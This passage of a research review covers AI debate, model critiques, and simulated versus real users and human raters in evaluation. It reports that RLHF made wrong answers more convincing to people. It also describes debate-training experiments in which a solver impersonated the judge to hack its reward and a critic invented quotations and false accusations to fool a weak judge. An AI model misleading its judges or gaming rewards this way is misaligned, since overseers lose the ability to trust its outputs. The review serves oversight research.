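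Carro and colleagues tried to make the starting points comparable by adding beliefs, some of them false, to the models' instructions. Half of these runs used a true general belief, such as that people have built supersonic aircraft, and the other half used the opposite belief. This lowered initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while accuracy for the other three models changed by less than two points.

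Two of the five models improved by seven to ten points, much as people did. But the low starting scores don't mean that the models were as ignorant as people, because the instructions asked each model to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps giving the false answer may be a poor judge or may be following the instruction to play a part, while one that changes its answer may be responding to the debate or falling back on what it learned in training.

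GPT-5.2's results suggest that instruction-following matters a lot here. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its wrong answers. When it was assigned a false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after the debate. The model's ability to judge arguments is unlikely to have differed that much between the two runs. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting instructions may explain some of these results.

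The evidence against small models is stronger. Without any assigned belief, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, though only Gemma's drop was statistically significant. These judges had more room to improve than the large models but still got worse. One reason was a strong bias towards whichever argument came first. Llama chose the true statement 83.3% of the time when its defender went first and 42.4% when its defender went second. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't show this bias when tested with assigned beliefs.

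The study is therefore evidence for using debate with people and against using very small models as judges. It is only weak evidence that large models benefit less than people. A fairer test would use questions that neither could answer from memory, such as questions about unpublished research results or events after the models' training. Khan and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this and found equal gains for people and models.

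### When judges already have strong opinions

Most people know little about mirror-image molecules, so few would have had strong opinions about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested claims about COVID-19, on which people did have strong opinions. The study had 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. They assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to relevant sources, and judges could question it over three rounds.

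| Judges' prior beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for the mainstream group but only 4.7 points for sceptics, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The figures come from 896 sessions, but each judge completed several, so the effective sample is smaller than 896.

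The consultancy results depend heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. According to the paper's detailed counts, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. The researchers made it defend the truth in about half of the sessions. If it did so in a share q of them, consultancy would match debate when:

$$84q + 37(1 - q) = 70 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.70$$

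So if an adviser were right more than about 70% of the time, people might do as well with the adviser alone as with a debate. This assumes that judges would behave the same way with a more reliable adviser, though they would probably trust it more. The comparison with consultancy is still a useful test of what happens when an AI system tries to mislead someone, but it is less informative about everyday use of an assistant that is usually right.

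Rahman and colleagues also gave debates to model judges. Judges with no assigned personality reached 69.8% accuracy, almost the same as people's 70.1%. Judges given personas that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 reached 78.5%. The researchers see this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. That may be right, but a persona that scores eight points higher than the people it imitates is a poor substitute for them in an experiment. The researchers would have overestimated how accurately people judge these debates if they had tested only the personas.

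### When the AI system is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested the situation most users face, in which an AI system is usually but not always right. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's first answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants made a guess, talked to the model and answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

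Talking to the model raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but a person who copied the model's first answer every time would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, with final accuracy at 73% for people who read them and 69% for people who didn't. The calculation from the COVID-19 study would predict roughly this result for an adviser that is right three quarters of the time.

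The arguments did help on the questions that the model had got wrong. This matters because an overseer's main job is to catch errors. However, the researchers found this effect in an exploratory analysis. People who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so they may have become more sceptical without becoming much better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 cases in which someone reached the right answer although the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In 40, people caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several questions. So people can sometimes catch a model's mistakes by questioning it, but their raw accuracy also includes cases in which the model corrected itself.

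Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, which had more encouraging results. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that some participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the assistant otherwise. This strategy is sensible, but its advantage would shrink as models learn what only people know now.

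### Critiques written by a model

A simpler way to help a judge is to have a model point out flaws in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model's critiques helped them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. When the code contained naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

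The critic models also reported problems that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer false ones. This is direct evidence that a person can improve AI oversight, at least when they understand the code well enough to check the model's criticisms.

Model judges seem to benefit from critiques too. When *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed the rebuttals from its debates and left only the critic's opening statement, the judges did just as well. In the pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. If people respond the same way, developers could show them one critique instead of a whole debate.

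This is worth testing before relying on it, because in the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges tended not to check what the critic told them, and a tired or busy person might do the same. The human studies of critiques don't settle the matter, because people can find more flaws without reaching more correct verdicts. For example, someone who accepts every complaint a critic makes will find many flaws but also reject many good answers.

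### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

The experiments so far used AI systems that had not been trained to convince the judge. Such training can change the results, because a system rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to do so even when it is wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human participants three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a QuALITY text or to a programming problem was correct. They found that RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. Participants accepted wrong answers more often after the model was trained with RLHF, by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the code.

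The 2026 ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* questioned what caused the effect. It reported that the original code had cut the QuALITY texts so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model didn't see the text at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. Some programming problems were also missing part of their descriptions.

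The researchers then repeated one of the two QuALITY experiments with a newer model and the full texts. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved accuracy in the original setup. When they restored the shortened texts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. According to the post, the original team said they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real reviewers can't read a long text for every answer. But the original paper didn't mention this choice and presented its training as a standard setup.

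The re-examination makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF misleads people as much as the original figures suggest, but it doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more of the wrong answers this particular model gave. The researchers didn't repeat the human study with the repaired model, so we still don't know how much well-designed RLHF misleads human judges.

### Training with debate, without people

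Debate is supposed to prevent this kind of failure by rewarding an opponent for exposing wrong answers. Testing that means training the debaters, which several teams have now done with model judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate QuALITY questions and found that this made a model judge more accurate.

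Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by using debate to improve a model's answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judgments in RLHF with a model's. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved difficult mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each solution was correct. In the debate version, the larger model also played a critic arguing that the solution was wrong.

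The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answers and never changed during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress and to train a separate model for comparison.

Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat. By the middle of training, nearly all of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for the model trained on correct answers. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the possible improvement:

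$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

Two percentage points is a small gain, but accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer, which is more useful. Developers who have no correct answers to compare against can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train too long.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers prevented this by capping critiques at 150 words. When they weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations in capital letters. Letting the solver reply kept the judge more accurate, though the solver then began to use capitals and accusations too. Kenton and colleagues contrast their main result with another 2026 project,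 on easier mathematics problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly fooled the judge.

These experiments show that debate can make training against a weak model judge more stable, at least for mathematics. This is direct evidence for developers who plan to use one model to train the next, but much weaker evidence about human overseers, because the debaters learned whatever worked on one particular judge. Most people would probably notice a solution disguised as the judge's own verdict. They might be more easily fooled by an invented quotation, especially if checking it meant rereading a page of algebra. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a person overseeing a superhuman system could fail in different ways from their model judge.

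The human experiments don't fill this gap, because Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues told their debaters to be persuasive but didn't train them to win. The debaters therefore made mistakes and bluffed as a general-purpose assistant would, not as a system would after learning over thousands of rounds what a judge will accept. Training might also improve honest debaters, so it could make human judges either more or less accurate.

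Researchers could test this without using people during training. They could save copies of the debaters at several stages of training, have each copy debate the same problems, and show the transcripts to people who know enough mathematics to follow them. If people judged the later copies' debates less accurately but the model judge did not, the debaters would have learned to mislead people in ways that the model judge's scores don't reveal.

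## Do simulated users predict how an assistant fares with real ones?

Tests with simulated users can often distinguish a good assistant from a poor one, but they don't reliably predict how often an assistant will succeed with real people. Most simulated users are more polite, more talkative and better organised than real ones, so assistants usually do better with them. Researchers can make simulators more realistic, but a simulator that sounds human doesn't necessarily predict results with real users.

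### How a user simulator works

To set up a user simulator, researchers give a language model a goal, such as returning a faulty air purifier, along with any facts it needs and often a persona, such as an impatient customer. The model writes an opening message and then responds to each of the assistant's replies until it ends the conversation. Some simulators then rate the assistant.

Safety researchers simulate users partly because some behaviour only appears in longer conversations. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, used simulated users to look for 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy. Most of these first appeared after several exchanges, so a test with single questions would have missed them.

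A current example, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), uses simulated users to evaluate how AI systems affect people. The simulator chats casually in character while pursuing objectives at particular points in the conversation. Before each message, it plans how to answer the last reply and steer towards the next objective. Every model faces the same simulator and scenarios, which makes the results easier to compare. Five of the project's own experts rated how realistic the simulated users seemed.

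Researchers also have an ethical reason to use simulators. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, simulates vulnerable users because experiments on real ones could cause psychological harm. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) similarly tests the companion app Replika using nine personas with conditions such as depression and eating disorders. Few ethics boards would let researchers recruit people with these conditions to find out whether the app makes them worse.

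### The same customer-service tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compares simulated and real customers on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to a shop or an airline. The agent can search and change a database but has to follow company policy, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. The benchmark normally simulates the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in its 165 tasks, three people per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

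They summarised the comparison in an index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how the user gives information, how the user handles uncertainty, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. Another compares users' ratings of the agent, and the last compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty. For each behaviour, the score depends on how close two rates are. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives:

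$$100 \times \frac{2 \times \min(49.0,\ 15.3)}{49.0 + 15.3} \approx 48$$

When the researchers compared groups of people with one another, they scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| What the index compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much information users give, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Uncertainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
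| Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Overall | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style and ratings account for about two thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, while the agent's success rate accounts for only 4%. A simulator could therefore score much better by writing shorter, blunter messages, without getting any better at predicting whether the agent succeeds.

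Even so, most general-purpose simulators made the agent look too good. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only his name and postcode, then didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, confirmed exactly what it wanted and finished in three. When the agent made mistakes, simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else, whereas people were more likely to complain.

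The size of the error depended on the simulator. On tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the simulated user differed from its rate with people by 9.6 percentage points on average. The rate differed between groups of people by 8.1 points on the same measure, so GPT-4o did almost as well as a second group of people would have. A developer can't know how closely a simulator matches people without human data to compare it with.

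Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or people erred in the opposite direction, and the agent did worse with them than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions; one model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator could therefore produce a realistic success rate by accident, if its confusion lowered the rate by as much as its helpfulness raised it.

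The success rate with human participants may also differ from the rate with real customers. Participants were acting, and someone with no purifier to return may give up sooner than a customer who wants her money back, which could make the success rate too low. On the other hand, the researchers used a language model to discard conversations in which participants hadn't followed the instructions well enough. In a check of 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including 6 that a researcher considered acceptable. Some participants in the discarded conversations may have been confused in the same ways as real customers, and excluding them would make the success rate too high.

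Simulators were also unreliable when rating the agent. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like people found the agent by about half the length of the scale, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete. The benchmark's automatic check often disagreed with people too. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passed. The 63.6% therefore measures whether the database was right, and customer satisfaction may have been higher or lower.

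### The choice of simulator and the choice of people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on shopping tasks from the same benchmark, changing only the simulator. The agent's success rate on 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulator to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a nine-point difference that would usually look like progress if it were between two agents.

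They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose them, they ran each task five times with a simulated user and picked three for each number of successes, from zero to five. On the hardest tasks, the agent's success rate was 0% with simulated users and 30.8% with Americans. On moderately difficult ones, it was 60% with simulated users and 39.0% with Americans.

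This seems to conflict with the "easy mode" finding, but how the researchers chose the tasks explains part of the difference. People couldn't do worse than the simulator on tasks where it had never succeeded. Some of those tasks may also have been easier than they looked, since an assistant with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Chance is a poor explanation for the result on the moderately difficult tasks, because if the researchers had rerun those with simulated users, the success rate would probably have stayed near 60% or risen towards the 68% average for all tasks.

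The hardest tasks also made up a sixth of this sample. Across all six levels, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans, which is a small gap. Without the hardest level, the figures are:

$$\text{simulated} = \frac{20 + 40 + 60 + 80 + 100}{5} = 60 \qquad \text{people} = \frac{6 \times 45.2 - 30.8}{5} \approx 48$$

That 12-point gap is close to the largest Zhou and colleagues found. Both studies therefore suggest that simulated users make most tasks too easy. It is less certain whether they also make the hardest tasks too hard.

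Simulated users also matched some people better than others. The average difference between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for White speakers of standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6% for the White speakers, and this gap was 19 points among people aged 55 and over. Among people aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country, the simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American English and for Indians, at 18.9 points each. Each age group in each country had only about 40 people, so the smaller differences between countries may be due to chance.

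Simulated failures could also mislead an agent's developers. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real ones, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the real ones. Most failures with real users began with the user, who might have misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. Developers who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might neglect how it deals with confused customers.

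### When the assistant knows the answer

Medical advice, like customer service, depends on the user supplying the right details, but mistakes matter more. In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name a relevant condition and decide what to do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

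| Who worked on the problem | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | about 61% | about 57% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group. The simulation correctly showed that performance drops in conversation, since simulated patients named far fewer conditions than the models did alone. But it also wrongly suggested that the models would be reasonably helpful to real people.

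*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) helps explain what goes wrong. It turned 396 exam questions, mostly in mathematics, into conversations in which people asked GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B for help. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama on its own, but the gap shrank to between 5 and 9 points when people used the models. When people got a question wrong with GPT-4o's help that it always answered correctly alone, it had given the right answer in only 36% of the conversations. Often the person had asked a slightly different question or left out an important number.

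An ordinary simulator missed many of these failures and greatly overestimated how well people would do. On questions set aside for testing, its results correlated with people's at 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Llama, where 1 would be a perfect match. Testing the models alone, with no simulated user, looks less realistic but predicted people's results better (0.49 and 0.61).

### Can researchers build better simulators?

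In two studies, prompting a simulator to behave more like real users did not reliably make it more accurate. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, ask questions and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but it also became too uncertain and no more emotional. Its likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its predictions of the agent's success got worse. Seshadri and colleagues gave their simulator a typical name and home city for each country they studied, which made it more accurate for Indian participants and less accurate for Kenyans.

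Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) report that detailed backstories don't reliably help either. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, they repeated 12 psychology and economics experiments with simulated participants. No combination of model and persona scored above 0.3 on their measure of how well effect sizes matched those in people, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding a backstory improved agreement on some findings and reduced it on others.

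When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on human conversations about 60% of the questions, the correlation between its results and people's on the other questions rose to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. This is a large improvement on the ordinary simulator, although for Llama it is only slightly better than testing the model alone.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that simulators can be good enough in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which people got help with mathematics or writing and then rated the assistant. Giving simulators profiles of these people, covering traits such as message length and feedback style, raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one.

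However, the researchers had extracted each profile from the same person's real conversation, so the correlations show how well a simulator can recreate users whom researchers have already observed. Predicting how new users will react is harder. Researchers can still reuse the profiles to test later assistants. Dou and colleagues did this with 18 models, but they had no human ratings of the new models, so nobody can tell whether the correlation held.

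*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) automates the search for realistic personas. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates them, and the researchers keep the versions whose conversations most resemble real ones on 19 measures, such as message length and how often users push back. They also reward variety, so that the personas don't all become equally irritable. The resulting personas contain specific instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the opening message.

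Sixteen people then read shopping conversations without knowing who had written the customer's messages. They judged the new simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. This test measures only how human the messages seem. The paper also reports a version of Zhou and colleagues' likeness index with only its four behavioural parts. It omits the parts for ratings and success rates, which a developer most needs when using a simulator to predict how an agent will do.

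The same paper goes further than most and tests whether better simulators lead to better agents. It compares an agent trained on conversations with the standard simulator to one trained on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent succeeded 29.5% of the time and the second 36.4%. If each agent had about half of the chats, the seven-point difference has a standard error of about six points, so it could easily be due to chance. The drop in unwanted actions, from 18.6% to 10.2%, is somewhat stronger evidence. Participants also saw cards with a language model's suggestions for what to say next, so their behaviour was not entirely their own.

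### What carries over to safety tests?

The tendency of simulated users to be easy to talk to probably carries over, because researchers have found it well beyond customer service. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas, including mental health, nutrition and law. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. General-purpose models playing the user wrote between 309 and 2,102, revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback. Their realism varied by area.

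In a safety test, this openness could make a chatbot look safer than it is. A real teenager with an eating disorder might ask only how to lose five kilos by June, whereas a simulated one might explain her condition before asking for a diet plan and so give the chatbot a clear warning.

Other safety tests probably err in the opposite direction. A simulator told to steer the conversation towards trouble, as in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, may provoke failures that ordinary users would rarely see. The model still produced those harmful replies, and developers can fix the failures without knowing how common they are. But the failure rate doesn't measure what share of real conversations would go wrong, and a low rate doesn't mean the model is safe with people who behave differently from the simulator.

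The numbers from customer service shouldn't be carried over to conversations about loneliness or self-harm, because both studies measured whether an agent made the right changes to a database, and these conversations have no equivalent. The results also don't show which groups a simulated patient would represent worst, though they are a good reason to check. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations.

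Simulated users may be better at comparing models than at estimating failure rates. In *PRISM-X*, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a chatbot, some of which the researchers had adapted to users' earlier preferences. Simulated versions of the same people ranked the chatbots in roughly the right order overall. But they predicted individual preferences poorly and were much more alike than the real participants. They also talked about different topics, which is a particular problem for safety testing because simulated users can't uncover dangerous replies to questions they never ask.

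It is harder to check whether simulated users are realistic when they represent vulnerable people than when they represent shoppers. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, had clinicians rate its simulated conversations, but cautions against drawing conclusions from those ratings. Clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. The simulated users may also reproduce stereotypes of people with a given condition. Real conversations would be a better comparison, if researchers could get them with users' consent.

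Simulators also can't show what a conversation does to the person having it. A program simulating a lonely user can record that a chatbot flattered it every day for a month, but it can't become dependent on the chatbot as a real person might. Ibrahim and colleagues handled a milder version of this problem by using simulated users to measure how often models behaved in human-like ways. They then had 1,101 people talk to a model and found that those behaviours made it seem more human to them.

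## How good must a human study be, and how small can it be?

A few hundred human judgments can be enough to correct a large simulation if they come from suitable people doing the right task. Many published human evaluations don't include enough detail to check this, so defenders of simulated humans can fairly object that human evaluation is no gold standard. That objection also undermines model judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have mostly justified these judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores, which may be unsound.

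### What published studies leave out

Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details that readers need to interpret or repeat a human evaluation. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16. Of the 284 papers they read in full, the median paper reported 7, and only five reported more than 13.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| What annotators judged, such as accuracy | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
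| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | 52% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure quality, such as training | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Error bars or similar | 10% |
| A calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

These figures show what papers reported, and a team may have trained its annotators well without mentioning it. The low figure for ethics review is also less worrying than it looks, since most labelling doesn't need it. But Mei and colleagues gave credit for even a brief mention of a detail, so the papers probably contain less usable information than the table suggests.

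Studies that skip sample-size calculations can be too small to detect a modest improvement. The median study had people judge 170 items. If people prefer a new assistant in 55% of 170 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7.5 points either way, so the new assistant may be no better than the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, a study needs about 780 comparisons, which would cost roughly $235 at AlpacaFarm's rates.

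User studies in explainable AI have similar weaknesses. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 607 papers with user studies. Most of the studies were hard to reproduce, and their participants and tasks were not much like real users and real tasks. Most also lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation, which looks like a real explanation but contains no useful information.

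Without a placebo, researchers can't tell whether an explanation helped people understand the system or merely reassured them. Similarly, in oversight experiments, people who judge answers more accurately after reading a debate may have been helped by the arguments or by spending five more minutes on the question.

### Whose judgment, and how researchers ask for it

Two groups of people can rate the same outputs very differently. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. One model judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

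Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the others', so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on the news article and hardly at all on which program had summarised it, so they were useless for comparing programs. Checking whether the crowdworkers agreed with one another would not have revealed this problem.

Narayanan doesn't establish which group was right, and only the experts saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones. The data also come from a single benchmark, SummEval. Still, a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is hard to interpret without knowing which humans.

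Researchers often use SummEval to validate model judges, but Chehbouni and colleagues found that researchers don't always give the judge the same task as the human annotators. The annotators rated five summaries side by side on a five-point scale. Some researchers had a model score one summary at a time, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100.

Human raters also tend to favour long answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with how they rated them. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, had the strongest association with ratings. Ratings rose by 5.6 points for each standard deviation increase in length, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt. Lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 Prolific participants rated longer answers higher whether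 they read or heard them, and favoured whichever answer came second.

This matters for safety if longer answers win comparisons that should depend on something else. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical advice, found that the preferred answers were systematically longer but no safer. The evidence that raters favour confident answers is weaker. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, refusals and disclaimers were associated with a loss of 2.1 points, but cautious wording made almost no difference.

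Longer answers can also be better. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges graded answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher because, according to the paper, they covered more of the criteria. Yet one model's answers were more than twice as long as another's and scored about the same on average. Human raters may still be biased toward length, but a correlation between length and ratings doesn't prove it. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing answers of similar length, as Shi and colleagues did when they tested DxHF.

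The form of the question can also change the result. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to judge them. When the lawyers compared documents in pairs, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. When they scored each document against a detailed list of criteria, the correlation was only 0.15, and the work took more than twice as long. The intended order isn't an independent measure of quality, but the gap is too large to treat the two methods as interchangeable.

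### When does a model judge agree with people?

Agreement between model judges and people varies widely by task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Whether 83% is good depends on how often the experts agree with one another.

On questions with clear rules, model judges may have little room for improvement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, people and a model judge decided whether replies broke specific rules. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time.

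Model judges do worse when the question is more subjective. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. The correlation between judges and people was 88% as high as the correlation among people for the quality of the answers, but 58% and 66% as high for two more subjective ratings.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make a strong case for using models to apply written rules. They labelled texts for yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, following the same instructions they gave to 13 language models. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and had trouble with the same texts. Clearer instructions increased both kinds of agreement. Crowdworkers agreed with the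 researchers much less than the models did, so a poorly motivated human sample can be worse than none.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders. That conclusion is reasonable for classifying political texts, but it doesn't extend to asking someone which holiday she would enjoy, because she isn't applying a rule that a model could apply equally well.

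High agreement can also be almost meaningless. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether legal analyses contained particular steps of reasoning. They agreed 97% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This can happen when nearly every analysis contains the step. Two annotators who each ticked "yes" at random 98% of the time would agree on 96% of cases. A model judge also matched the annotators' consensus 97% of the time, which is poor evidence that it would notice a missing step.

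### Correcting many simulated labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference lets researchers combine a small human study with a large simulated one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this statistical method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

Suppose a simulator compares a new assistant with an old one on 10,000 requests and prefers the new one 70% of the time. People and the simulator then both judge another 200 requests, drawn at random from the same source. People prefer the new assistant 58% of the time, and the simulator prefers it 69% of the time. The simulator is therefore 11 points too generous, and the corrected estimate takes this into account:

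$$70\% + (58\% - 69\%) = 59\%$$

In general, the estimate is the simulator's average on the large set plus the average human-minus-simulated difference on the small set. If the researchers had used only the simulator, they would have reported an incorrect estimate of 70% with a margin of error of only 0.9 points.

The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often people and the simulator agree on individual requests. Count a preference for the new assistant as 1 and for the old one as 0, so that each human-minus-simulated difference is 1, 0 or −1. If the two agree 80% of the time, the differences have a variance of 0.20 − 0.11² ≈ 0.188. The simulated labels have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error is then:

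$$\sqrt{\frac{0.188}{200} + \frac{0.21}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.031$$

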